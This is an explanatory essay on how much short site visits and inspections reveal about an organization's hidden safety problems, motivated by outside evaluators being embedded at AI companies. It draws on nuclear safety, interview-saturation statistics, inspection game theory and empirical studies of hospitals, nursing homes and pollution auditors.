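# How much short site visits reveal about an organization's real safety culture

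## What safety culture is and what a site visit consists of

A site visit is a stay of a few hours to a few weeks in which outsiders watch an organization at work, interview its staff and read its documents. The visitors may be government inspectors, hospital accreditors, teams of engineers from other nuclear plants, consultants or journalists. Many of them leave with an opinion about the organization's safety culture. Safety culture is the shared assumptions, values and habits that determine how an organization treats risk when safety competes with other goals, such as output or a deadline. The hard test of such an opinion is whether the visitors detected any hidden dysfunction, meaning a serious safety problem that the official account leaves out but that some insiders know about or that shows in their work.

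How much visitors can find out became a pressing question for AI companies in September 2026. A researcher's resignation from the AI developer Anthropic set off public alarm, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside safety evaluators desks and access badges in its offices (Ough, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, 2026). In October, a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, began to receive access like an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anyone who reads such a team's findings will have to decide how much to trust them.

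### Where the term comes from

The phrase "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine blew up during a test. That August, Soviet scientists and engineers explained the accident to foreign experts at a meeting in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), then wrote a summary report, INSAG-1. The group later wrote in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) that it had coined the term in INSAG-1 to name the safety regime that should prevail at a nuclear plant.

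The term "safety culture" spread before anyone had settled what it meant or how to check for it. INSAG tried to settle both in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4, 1991). It defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that makes sure nuclear safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". By this definition, a plant that neglects safety has no safety culture. In the wider sense, which is more useful for judging site visits, every organization has one, good or bad. *What is safety culture?*, from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, lists several other definitions, from "the way we do things around here" to "a safety ethic", and says there is no universal definition.

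INSAG-4 also contains the premise behind assessment visits, which is that attitudes are intangible but lead to "tangible manifestations" that an assessor can use to test the underlying attitudes. Good procedures alone are not enough to show a good safety culture, since people can follow them mechanically. INSAG expected everyone in the industry to respond to its description of a good safety culture with "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of detailed questions for organizations to ask themselves.

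INSAG's first report on Chernobyl shows the risk of relying on a host's account. In 1986 its members found the Soviet explanation plausible and, as they admitted in the IAEA report of 1992, did not try to work out alternatives. That explanation put nearly all the blame on the operators. Later Soviet inquiries showed that several of the operators' supposed violations were not violations, and that the reactor's design deserved much more of the blame. Its control rods, for example, could at first speed up the reaction they were supposed to stop. INSAG had warned at the time that it would be surprising if a report written so fast proved right in every detail. The Vienna meeting was not a site visit, but a visiting team also often has little time and relies on its host for most of the facts.

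### Three levels of culture

The usual explanation of why culture is hard to see comes from the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein. His *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010) distinguishes three levels of culture. Artefacts are what a newcomer can see, hear and feel, such as buildings, equipment, documents, rituals and behaviour. Espoused values are what members say they believe in. Basic assumptions are beliefs so settled that members no longer think of them as beliefs and find it hard to imagine acting on any others.

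A case from Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, illustrates all three. Workers in New York had to wear safety glasses in manholes. On a hot day they left the glasses off because the lenses steamed up and they could not see what they were doing.

The glasses, the written rule and the bare faces are artefacts. A visitor who came on a cool morning might have seen glasses on every face and noted full compliance; one who came on the hot day would have noted the opposite. Neither could have said from the sight alone whether the crew was careless, badly trained or making a considered choice. The espoused value is what a supervisor would probably have offered if asked, that safety comes first and the rule applies to everyone. The crew might well have agreed, and meant it. The assumption underneath is that the job has to get done, and that a rule which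 gets in the way of the job can bend. Schein saw this often in a power company, where employees broke rules partly to meet management's targets and partly for the satisfaction of an efficient, elegant piece of work. (There is also a safety argument for taking the glasses off. A worker who cannot see his own hands in a manhole is not safe either.)

Visitors meet the first two levels early because they can see the first and ask about the second. Schein described artefacts as easy to observe and very difficult to decipher, and observers tend to interpret them through their own background. Someone who associates informality with idleness will see a relaxed office as inefficient. Asking people helps, but their answers may describe aspirations rather than practice. Hewlett-Packard preached teamwork, but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get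 ahead. Members rarely state their assumptions, and since nearly everyone in the group shares them, there are no arguments about them for a visitor to overhear.

Assessors know least about this third level. Packer's *A framework for the organizational assumptions underlying safety culture* (2002) found plenty of nuclear industry literature on artefacts and espoused values, but a general lack of understanding of assumptions. Similarly, the IAEA's training guide *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) places 29 characteristics of safety culture at the first two levels and six at the third. The guide attributes this difference to artefacts being much easier to identify.

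A longer stay helps, but time may not matter most. Schein thought that even an ethnographer who has spent a long time in an organization still has to ask groups why they do what they do. He described a consultant who gets to the third level by asking a group of workers what the important rules in their job are, whether it is ever all right to break one, and why it is all right in that case. The answer to the last question reveals the underlying assumption. This could take an afternoon if the workers are willing to talk, so Schein's model doesn't rule out learning something deep on a short visit.

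Schein's model conflicts with the idea that an organization has a single safety culture. He identified at least three subcultures in any organization: executives who watch the finances, engineers who want to design human error out, and operators who cope with the surprises. A member of one electric company crew told him that one person might now be able to do a job that used to take two, as the company claimed, but not as safely. A visitor who spent the week with executives would have heard about the efficiency gain rather than the crew member's safety concern.

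Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what staff say, usually in a questionnaire, about the priority of safety at their workplace at one time. The IAEA guide of 2002 describes climate as shorter-lived than culture and closer to people's awareness, and Schein classes it as an artefact, a product of underlying assumptions. The manhole crew could have rated their employer's concern for safety highly and still left the glasses off. After a round of layoffs, the ratings might have dropped with no change in how anyone worked. So even when a survey measures climate accurately, drawing conclusions about culture requires a separate inference.

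### What happens on a visit

The IAEA has published unusually detailed guidelines for reviewers on its Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) missions, in which experts from other countries spend about three weeks at a nuclear plant. Under these guidelines, the operator requests the mission 18 to 24 months ahead. A year or more before the visit, the team's leaders hold a three-day meeting at the plant, where they agree the scope with its management and train the staff in the reviewers' techniques. The plant then assesses itself and sends the results to the team at least a month before the visit.

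The visit opens with a meeting of the team, senior management and the regulator. That afternoon, the team splits into groups to tour as much of the plant as possible. The typical timetable then leaves nine working days for the review itself. Reviewers sample documents, interview staff singly or in small groups, and watch people work; the guidelines give priority to direct observation. Late each afternoon, every reviewer tries to agree on the day's facts with a "counterpart", a staff member chosen by management. A liaison officer from the plant is invited to the team's daily meeting. The team spends the remaining days drafting, and each reviewer presents the findings at a closing meeting. According to the IAEA's *What happens during an OSART mission?*, these findings should surprise nobody, since the team leader briefs the plant manager every day.

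Reviews aimed at culture follow much the same course. The IAEA's *ASCOT Guidelines* (1996), written for a safety-culture assessment service, send reviewers first to the national regulator, then to corporate headquarters and then to the plant. On the tour, reviewers look for leaks, rubbish, poor lighting, missing labels and missing hard hats. They also check log-books and the backlog of defects. The interviews matter most. Many plants can produce a safety audit programme and reports, so the guidelines tell reviewers to ask the people being audited whether they think their auditors are competent, and whether anyone argues about the findings before acting on them. Some assessors add focus groups, which Schein preferred to individual interviews because he saw culture as a property of the group.

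According to the same guidelines, the "biggest problem" of such a review is finding, in a short period, tangible evidence of something essentially intangible. They also suggest that a good first impression from the tour may indicate an effective safety culture. That impression is useful evidence only to the extent that badly run plants are less likely than well-run ones to look tidy on the day.

Visits differ in several respects that bear on what they can find:

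- **Notice.** The host of an announced visit knows the date in advance; the host of an unannounced one does not. An OSART mission is about as announced as a visit can be.
- **Length.** An OSART mission lasts about three weeks, and its follow-up a year or more later four or five days. Other inspectors have a single afternoon.
- **Choice of interviewees.** The ASCOT Guidelines ask for a representative sample of opinion, and also have reviewers talk with "nominated staff and managers". These two aims pull against each other if the managers do the nominating.
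- **Company in the room.** A technician may describe a shortcut to a stranger and leave it out when the head of department is sitting at the same table.
- **Money.** An assessor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be gentle. An open letter on AI companies, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks that evaluators accept no payment that depends on what they find, and have no other significant business with the company.
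- **Publication.** The IAEA lifts restrictions on an OSART report 90 days after submitting it, unless the country concerned asks to keep it restricted. A journalist needs no such consent, but usually gets to see less.

Long notice and a cooperative host are reasonable for an OSART mission because the plant has asked for advice. The IAEA says the mission is neither a regulatory inspection nor an audit. The plant's self-assessment is supposed to find problems before the visitors do, and managers who want help have a reason to be candid. A problem arises if someone later cites the report as proof that the plant had nothing to hide.

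### How a problem escapes the visitor

Some problems are gone or out of sight by the time the visitor arrives. Staging means changing premises, records, behaviour or testimony for the duration of a visit. A foreman who knew when the inspector was coming could tell the manhole crew to keep their glasses on that day, or send them to a cooler job. There is no sharp line between staging and honest preparation. If a plant repairs a leaking valve because reviewers are due, the leak is fixed, but the visitors can't see that valves there normally leak for months.

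Other problems persist without anyone mentioning them. Fear of the boss is the obvious reason, but Schein described a less obvious one. A subordinate from a culture in which one never embarrasses a superior knows that the boss's plan will fail, but says nothing. When it fails and the boss asks what went wrong, he blames bad luck. It would not have occurred to him to do otherwise. An outsider who interviewed him would have no reason to suspect that he had withheld anything. Some other staff would answer truthfully if the visitor thought to ask.

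The third possibility is that insiders no longer see a problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her 1996 study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986. Engineers had repeatedly found damage to the seals of the booster rockets after earlier flights. The design did not allow for such damage, but each safe return made it easier to accept as a normal risk of flying. By Vaughan's account, the people involved were mostly following their organization's rules as they understood them, so they had little to conceal.

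Before the fatal test at Chernobyl, the operators switched off the emergency core cooling system and ran the reactor at half power without it for far longer than the test required. They had the chief engineer's approval, in accordance with regulations, so a visitor who checked only for authorization would have found nothing wrong. INSAG concluded in the IAEA report of 1992 that this did not affect the accident, but that disabling protection was treated "rather lightly" both by staff and in the procedures.

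An unannounced visit makes staging harder but doesn't help reveal a risk that everyone on site considers normal. Private interviews can get people to speak more openly, but only about things they recognize as wrong. People seldom hide what they think is fine, so a normalized risk, unlike the other two cases, may be in full view. The visitor then needs enough technical knowledge to recognize the practice as abnormal.

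## The probability that a short visit finds a hidden problem

Visitors who rely on interviews can miss a known problem because they never meet anyone who knows about it, or because the people they meet who do know don't mention it. A small model shows how quickly these two obstacles together reduce the chance of finding the problem. Its inputs are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, not measurements of any real organization.

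### The chance of hearing about it

Take a company of 2,000 people with a serious safety problem that 60 of them know about. The share who know, p, is 3%. Visitors pick staff at random and interview them one at a time. Someone who knows about the problem mentions it with probability d, and someone who doesn't know can't mention it. Each interview therefore has a probability of p times d of bringing the problem up. Suppose also that the interviews are independent, so that one person's silence makes the next person's no more likely. The chance that a single interview passes without a mention is 1 − pd, and the chance that all n interviews do is that number multiplied by itself n times. The chance of hearing about the problem at least once is whatever remains:

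1 − (1 − pd)^n

If the visitors hold 15 interviews and everyone who knows about the problem is willing to say so, they have a 37% chance of hearing about it. If only one in three of those people would talk, the chance falls to 14%. To raise it to 90%, the visitors would need about 230 interviews, far more than a small team can hold in a week or two.

The same 15 interviews are much more likely to uncover the problem if they are held in the right department. Suppose the 60 people who know about it all work in one department of 200, so that 30% of that department knows. Even if only one in three of them would talk, 15 interviews there have a 79% chance of uncovering it. The choice of interviewees matters far more than their number, but visitors can only choose well if they already have some idea of where the trouble is.

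Researchers who plan interview studies use the same formula. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (Weller, Vickers and colleagues, 2018) explains that an idea one person in five would bring up has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 14 interviews, if the independence assumption holds. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (Squire, Giombi and colleagues, 2024) points out that planning this way requires the researcher to know beforehand what the themes are and how common they are. Visitors looking for a hidden problem know neither, so they can't use the formula to decide how many interviews are enough. They can still use it to see how easily 15 interviews could miss something that few people know.

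It also counts a single mention as success, which is a lenient standard. One complaint might be a grudge or a misunderstanding, and a careful team may want to hear it twice before reporting it. Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, calculated that it takes 29 interviews to have an 80% chance of two mentions of a theme that one person in ten would raise. The troubled department has that rate, because 30% of its people know about the problem and a third of those would talk. Fifteen interviews there have a 45% chance of producing two mentions, compared with 1% for fifteen interviews across the whole company.

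For a risk that everyone on site has come to see as normal, p is close to zero, and more interviews hardly help.

### When staff stay silent together

Independence is the least realistic assumption in the model. People in one company have the same bosses, and the same lawyers may have briefed them. They may all remember what happened to the last person who complained. If one of them is guarded with visitors, the others probably are too.

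Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone is guarded and says nothing, and a 50% chance that people are as open as before. Fifteen interviews in the troubled department now have a 40% chance of uncovering the problem, half of the earlier 79%. A hundred interviews raise the chance to just under 50%, and more interviews can't raise it above 50%. A second visit under the same conditions doesn't help much either. Two visits of fifteen interviews each have a 48% chance of uncovering the problem, compared with 64% if the visits were independent, because a workforce that was guarded the first time is still guarded the second time. To do better, visitors have to change the conditions, for instance by talking to people who have left the company and no longer depend on it.

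The model also assumed that the visitors pick the interviewees, but the host often picks at least some of them, which tends to lower p. Even an honest manager asked to nominate 15 people for a safety review will think of colleagues who are articulate, senior and proud of the place, and these may be the people least likely to know about the problem or to see it as one. If 6% of the nominees know about it, compared with 30% of the department, the chance of hearing about it drops from 79% to 26% (leaving aside the possibility that everyone is guarded). A manager who knows exactly who is worried can reduce p to zero by leaving those people off the list. Nomination may also lower d, because the nominees realize that their boss knows who spoke to the visitors.

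### Why hearing nothing new is weak evidence

Interviewers often stop when they no longer hear anything new. Researchers call this point saturation, and visitors who reach it may feel they understand the organization.

*How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (Guest, Bunce and Johnson, 2006) is the best-known test of how soon saturation comes. It used interviews with 60 women recruited among sex workers in Ghana and Nigeria, about how women talk about sex and how accurately they answer researchers' questions about it. Analysts gave each distinct idea in the transcripts a code and counted the new codes after every six interviews. The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes, of which 80 had appeared by the sixth interview and 100 by the twelfth. The 30 Nigerian interviews then added only five more. Guest and colleagues concluded that twelve interviews should usually be enough when the aim is to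 describe perceptions and experiences shared by members of a fairly uniform group.

A hidden problem is often something that only a few people know. Even in this study, the first twelve interviews produced 97% of the most common codes but only 82% of the least common ones. The count could not include anything that all 60 women kept to themselves, and Guest and colleagues warn in a note that something a person doesn't mention is not necessarily absent or unimportant. Lack of trust may be one reason people leave things out, since about half of the transcripts contained the idea that a woman needs to trust another woman before she will discuss sexual matters with her.

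Rare items also keep turning up for as long as the interviews continue. Squire and colleagues reanalyzed five studies of 30 to 70 online interviews each, with patients or doctors. The first 15 to 23 interviews produced 90% of the codes, but the last new code came in the final interview or close to it. Between 44% and 64% of the codes that first appeared after the 90% point came from only one interview. This hardly matters for most research, because a view held by one patient in 50 won't change the conclusions. On a safety visit, however, the one engineer who has seen the falsified test results may matter more than everyone else on the interview list.

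The most awkward result for visitors comes from Weller and colleagues, who analysed 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits, illnesses or things that mothers do. They defined saturation as the point where one more person would add less than one new item. Reaching it took a median of 75 interviews, with a range of 15 to 194. To their surprise, saturation came sooner when each person said less, even though those interviews missed more of the important items. Ten people who listed all they could produced 95% of the most important items, but only 53% when the analysis counted just three answers from each person.

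Interviews with a guarded workforce could therefore reach saturation sooner than interviews with a frank one. If everybody gives the same approved account, visitors might hear nothing new after the fourth interview and could easily mistake this for agreement based on experience.

A formal stopping rule doesn't solve this. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a rule by Francis and colleagues under which researchers might hold ten interviews and then stop once three more have yielded nothing new. In the company of 2,000, where 3% know about the problem and a third of those would talk, there is an 88% chance that nobody mentions it in 13 interviews. There is a 97% chance that nobody mentions it in the last three, which are supposed to show that it is safe to stop.

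### How far one visit should change an opinion

A visit that reports no serious problem (a "clean visit") is still evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on the visit's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Sensitivity is the probability that the visit reports a problem when there is one, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports a problem when there is none.

Suppose that, before the visit, a reader of the report thinks there is a 30% chance that the company has a serious hidden problem. Let the sensitivity be 40%, as for the 15 interviews in the right department with a workforce that may be guarded. Let the false-alarm rate be 10%. These inputs are as illustrative as the earlier ones. The easiest way to see what follows is to imagine 1,000 companies like this one, each with one visit:

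| | Visit reports a problem | Clean visit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the problem | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Doesn't have it | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |

Of the 810 companies with a clean visit, 180 have the problem, so a clean visit should lower the estimated probability of a problem only from 30% to 22%. Of the 190 with an adverse finding, 120 have the problem, so an adverse finding should raise the estimate from 30% to 63%.

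Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result in terms of odds. The reader starts with odds of 3 to 7 that the company has the problem and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is if the company has the problem than if it doesn't. This ratio is 40% divided by 10%, or 4, for the adverse finding, and 60% divided by 90%, or two thirds, for the clean visit. The adverse finding therefore raises the odds to 12 to 7, while the clean visit lowers them only to 2 to 7.

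Reducing false alarms would make an adverse finding stronger evidence of a problem but would barely change what a clean visit shows. If the visitors checked their facts well enough to cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, an adverse finding would raise the probability of a problem to 94%. A clean visit would still leave it at 21%, because the visit would still miss six in ten problems. A clean visit is reassuring only when sensitivity is high. With a sensitivity of 90% and the original false-alarm rate of 10%, it would lower the probability to about 5%.

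This asymmetry doesn't hold for every visit, because some visitors readily find fault. If a team reports a serious problem in 95% of the companies that have one and in 60% of those that don't, its adverse finding raises the probability only from 30% to 40%, while a clean visit lowers it to about 5%. The result also depends on the initial probability. If that is only 5%, an adverse finding with the original sensitivity and false-alarm rate raises it to 17%, which justifies a closer look but not a firm conclusion.

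### Random and predictable inspections

So far the host has not reacted to the visitors, except perhaps by choosing whom they meet. Game theorists have studied inspectors and hosts who each try to anticipate the other. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), traces this work from its start in arms control in the 1960s to its later use in auditing and environmental surveillance.

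The simplest example is ticket inspection. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) analysed public transport in Munich, where the city treasurer had complained in 1997 that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, dodging the fare is cheaper on average than paying it when inspectors check fewer than 5% of passengers (the fare divided by the fine), and more expensive when they check more. Some people still dodge the fare when exactly 5% are checked, because if everyone paid, the operator would save money by cutting checks, and dodging would again be cheaper than paying. The stable share of dodgers is the cost of one check divided by the fine, or 2.5% if a check costs €1.50. At that share, the fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors.

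Munich's fines did not stop fare dodging. Avenhaus thought one reason was that the checks weren't truly random, and habitual dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they could check tickets. Fare dodging is easy to suspend and leaves no trace, so a passenger who buys a ticket because an inspector is coming looks just like one who always does. Inspections reveal little about violations of this kind unless they come as a surprise.

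Surprise matters less when evidence of a violation lasts. Avenhaus also considered a nuclear or chemical facility whose operator gains from a violation for as long as it continues. A thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation, and one extra inspection during the year is meant to find it sooner. If the operator can see the extra inspection happen, the inspector's best plan is a fixed date, which is the middle of the year if inspections are error-free. The violation then goes undetected for half a year whether the operator starts it in January or right after the extra inspection. Randomizing the date doesn't help in this case, but it does if the operator has to choose a starting date without knowing whether the extra inspection has already happened. The violation then lasts about 37% of the year on average.

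There is also a case for telling people exactly what the inspectors will check. Lazear (2006) made it for school exams in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, using speeding drivers as an analogy. Suppose the police can patrol 10 kilometres of a 100-kilometre road, speeding is worth €2 to a driver on each kilometre, and the fine is €10. If the patrols could be anywhere, the expected fine is €1 per kilometre, and everyone speeds everywhere. If the police announce where they are, drivers slow down on those 10 kilometres. With a fine of €50, secrecy works better. The expected fine is then €5 per kilometre, so secret patrols slow drivers down on the whole road, while an announcement would let them speed on the other 90 kilometres. Lazear concludes that students who find learning hard should know the exact exam requirements in advance.

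*A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) showed that the best strategy for keeping crime down can also include occasional bursts of intense policing at random times.

These arguments are about changing behaviour, which a visit may do while revealing very little. For example, a regulator that announces a check of fire doors will probably find that they work, but will learn nothing about the sprinklers.

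A visit that usually misses problems can still deter them if the penalty is large. In Avenhaus's model of a state under an arms control treaty, the state obeys if the chance of detection exceeds its gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty. If the penalty equals the gain, the chance of detection has to be more than 50%. With the 14% chance from the first example, the penalty would have to be more than six times the gain. This assumes the host knows it is breaking a rule and weighs the risk.

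An inspector can announce that visits will be random without revealing their dates. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) studied an inspector who has fewer inspections than there are periods to cover, and a host who can count them. With one inspection in twelve months, and a penalty as large as the gain from a violation, his formula gives each of the first eleven months a 1 in 13 chance of the visit and the last month a 2 in 13 chance. If the inspector can credibly commit to these odds in advance, the host obeys the rules as long as an inspection is still to come. But if the visit falls in March, the host can break the rules without being caught for the remaining nine months of the year, unless the inspector has kept the right to come back.

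## Experiments on inspections: notice, presence and pay

Inspection games are models of how a calculating host would behave. Researchers have also measured how hospitals, nursing homes and factories behave when inspectors come. Most of these studies rely either on a record that is kept whether or not anyone is watching, such as a payroll or the counter in a soap dispenser, or on a second measurement that the host didn't expect.

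### When an auditor is in sight

Many hospitals check hand-washing by sending auditors onto the wards to watch and count. Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, tested whether the auditors' presence changes the count. (The Hawthorne effect, or observer effect, is a change in people's behaviour because they know someone is watching.) For eight months, an electronic system in two units of a teaching hospital logged every use of soap and alcohol rub and tracked the auditors' movements. Dispensers within sight of an auditor were used 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 for dispensers out of sight at the same time. In the few minutes before an auditor arrived, the rate was 1.50, so the auditors probably hadn't just picked a busy time, and staff probably hadn't known they were coming.

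The increase appeared in the hallways, with no significant change inside patient rooms. The system also counted dispenser uses rather than the share of required hand cleanings that took place. Some of the extra uses may have been only to impress the auditor.

*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* measured compliance with and without human observers in two rooms of an intensive care unit in São Paulo. When human observers and sensors monitored the rooms together, the observers recorded 65% compliance and the sensors 71%. When the sensors ran round the clock with no observer there, they recorded 40%. Part of this drop could reflect the night shift, which may have had different habits. The observers were fairly accurate about what happened in front of them, but they would have been wrong to assume it was normal, and more training in counting would not have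 corrected that error.

The effect also wears off quickly once the auditor leaves, according to *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020), which compared auditors with electronic monitoring. Its size depends on the behaviour. The expert review *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* reports a larger effect where there are many occasions to observe, compliance is low to begin with, and complying is easy. Hand-washing is an extreme case because the dispenser is on the wall and takes seconds to use.

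Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys*, looked at deaths, because cleaner hands in the hallway might make no difference to patients. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, sends its surveyors without warning. Hospitals can't choose the week, so patients admitted during a survey should resemble those admitted shortly before or after it, and in this study they did. The researchers compared about 245,000 admissions in survey weeks at 1,984 hospitals with 1.46 million in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. All the patients were on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people.

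Of the patients admitted during a survey, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. In major teaching hospitals the adjusted gap was 0.38 points, also with a wide confidence interval. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall result, because a fall this large appeared in only about 0.5% of 1,000 random reshuffles of the survey dates.

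Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Miller reported in *Under Scrutiny*, an article for Harvard Medical School, that the effect faded soon after the surveyors left, and that most of what they check, such as hospital infections, had not measurably improved. The researchers suspected that doctors and nurses pay closer attention when they know they are being watched. If so, the surveyors saw hospitals that were slightly safer than usual, in a way they would not have detected with their checklists.

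### When the host knows the date

If people behave so differently in front of an auditor, surprise visits might uncover far more than announced ones. The best test of this is a Danish randomized trial, reported in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017). Doctors had complained that preparing for accreditation surveys took time away from patients, and the accrediting institute wanted to know whether it should stop giving notice.

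Twenty-three of the country's 30 public hospitals took part. Each received a date for a meeting where surveyors would present their findings to management, and each was led to believe that the survey would fill the two days before that meeting. The surveyors visited eleven hospitals on those days and arrived at the other twelve about three months early. They worked in pairs, a doctor and a nurse, and checked departments against 113 indicators of good practice.

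The hospitals fully met the standard in 96.5% of the checks on announced surveys and 96.0% on unannounced ones. Compliance was an estimated 0.6 percentage points lower on unannounced surveys, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that surprise would double the share of shortfalls, from 5% to 10%. The result rules out an increase that large, but not a smaller one that could still matter. Adding 2.5 points to the announced group's 3.5% would mean about 70% more shortfalls.

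The hospitals also had little to gain from preparing, because the results would stay unpublished and could not affect accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues therefore considered it possible that managers in the announced group chose not to prepare, although they found no proof of this. In that case the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals. The surprise group was expecting a visit three months later and may already have started preparing for it. Either possibility would shrink the difference between the groups, and a visit that could make a hospital lose its accreditation might well have produced a larger one.

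A Dutch study of nursing homes also found that notice made little difference. In *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013), inspectors visited homes first without notice and later with it. The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks, or different ones. They gave a better view of the care residents were receiving, while the announced visits were better for assessing the organization providing it. Because the unannounced visit always came first, the homes may have fixed some problems before the second visit, and the inspectors may have known by then where to look. Klerks and colleagues also searched the literature for other comparisons and found only three relevant articles.

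Finnish food inspections suggest the opposite. In *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, 51% of announced inspections ended with the top grade, A, compared with 38% of unannounced ones. The share with a C was 6.5% for announced inspections and 16% for unannounced ones. Dairies showed hardly any gap in top grades. Notice was not assigned at random, so if inspectors prefer to surprise businesses they already distrust, part of the gap reflects the businesses. But notice may also have contributed, because the items that differed most were ones a manager could put right with a day's warning: the display of the last inspection report, hygiene in storage areas, and the staff's working clothes.

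These results are easier to reconcile when we consider how long each thing takes to change. A nurse can reach for the hand rub as soon as she sees an auditor, so advance notice makes no difference to the hand hygiene the auditor observes. A shortage of experienced staff might take a year to fix, and a few weeks' warning won't hide it from anyone who knows what to look for. Notice matters for problems such as dirty storerooms and gaps in patient files, which the host can fix between the warning and the visit but not in the few minutes after the visitors arrive.

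A trial of notice can also miss a strong effect of the surveyors' presence. The Danish surveyors worked in the open at all 23 hospitals. If staff behaved better in front of them, they presumably did so in both groups, and the improvement cancelled out when the researchers subtracted one group's results from the other's. The trial therefore does not show that surveyors see normal work on announced visits, because staff could have behaved better than usual on both kinds of visit.

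Regulators have adopted short-notice assessments without waiting for better evidence. Australia trialled them in 2017 and now requires accreditors to assess all its hospitals at short notice (for example, 48 hours), according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*.

### When inspections come round every year

US nursing homes provide the most detailed evidence of what organizations do around the time of a visit, because they must report every worker's hours for every day. State inspectors arrive officially unannounced and stay for about five days. Their findings affect a home's public star rating, and a very bad result can cut the home off from public funding, so these homes have a motive to prepare, which the Danish hospitals lacked.

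Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, followed more than 15,000 nursing homes day by day. Staffing peaked on the day before an inspection ended, when nurses worked 8% more hours than normal and nurse assistants worked 3.4% more. The homes also admitted fewer patients, 9% below normal on the lowest day, and temporarily discharged more, with a peak of 4% above normal before the staffing peak. Nearly all of these extra discharged patients later returned to the same home, mostly from a hospital. These changes raised the number of staff per patient while inspectors were present. The day after inspectors left, staff hours fell back to normal or slightly below.

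The resulting ratings overstate the homes' usual quality, but they still help to tell better homes from worse ones. Chen and Dillender compared patients who lived closer to a home with an above-median inspection rating with patients who lived closer to a lower-rated one, so that the patients' own choices would not distort the result. They estimated that a stay in a higher-rated home lowered the risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. If every home improves by roughly the same amount for the inspectors, their ranking stays the same. The link between ratings and survival was stronger among homes that added fewer staff during inspections. However, a reader who has a report on only one organization has no ranking to use and has to decide how much to discount the absolute result.

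Nursing homes may expect an inspection even when it is unannounced. Federal rules require one at least every 15 months and about once a year on average, and 74% take place between 40 and 60 weeks after the last. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) tracked homes' effort between inspections with an index based mainly on staffing. Effort fell but stayed somewhat high for about 20 weeks after an inspection, while inspectors might return to check on corrections. It then stayed low until about week 35, when it began to rise as the next inspection became likely.

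Patients' survival followed the same U-shaped curve. Their predicted survival, based only on what was known before admission, did not change over the cycle, so a healthier mix of patients probably doesn't explain the result. Homes also increased their effort sooner in states with shorter gaps between inspections, as one would expect if the schedule caused the pattern. An inspector who arrives in week 50 may therefore see a home that has been getting ready for months, even though nobody there knew the date.

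Gandhi and colleagues then used a model fitted to these data to simulate other schedules. They estimated that the threat of inspection now saves 886 lives a year. The same number of inspections at unpredictable times would save 10% more lives, the same gain as from 10% more inspections on the present schedule. Homes' effort rises quickly as the risk of inspection increases from zero, then more slowly, so a small constant risk achieves more than a large one concentrated in a few months. However, some homes would go a long time without a visit, and the regulator would have 2.7% less information about quality in an average week. These figures assume that homes would respond to a new schedule as they responded to changing risk under the old one.

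### When the auditor depends on the client

A visitor can also see a problem and leave it out of the report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must choose and pay a private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and reports pollution readings to the state regulator. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the area, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported readings they hadn't taken.

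Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these terms for a randomly selected half of 473 plants. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and those furthest off earned 35,000.

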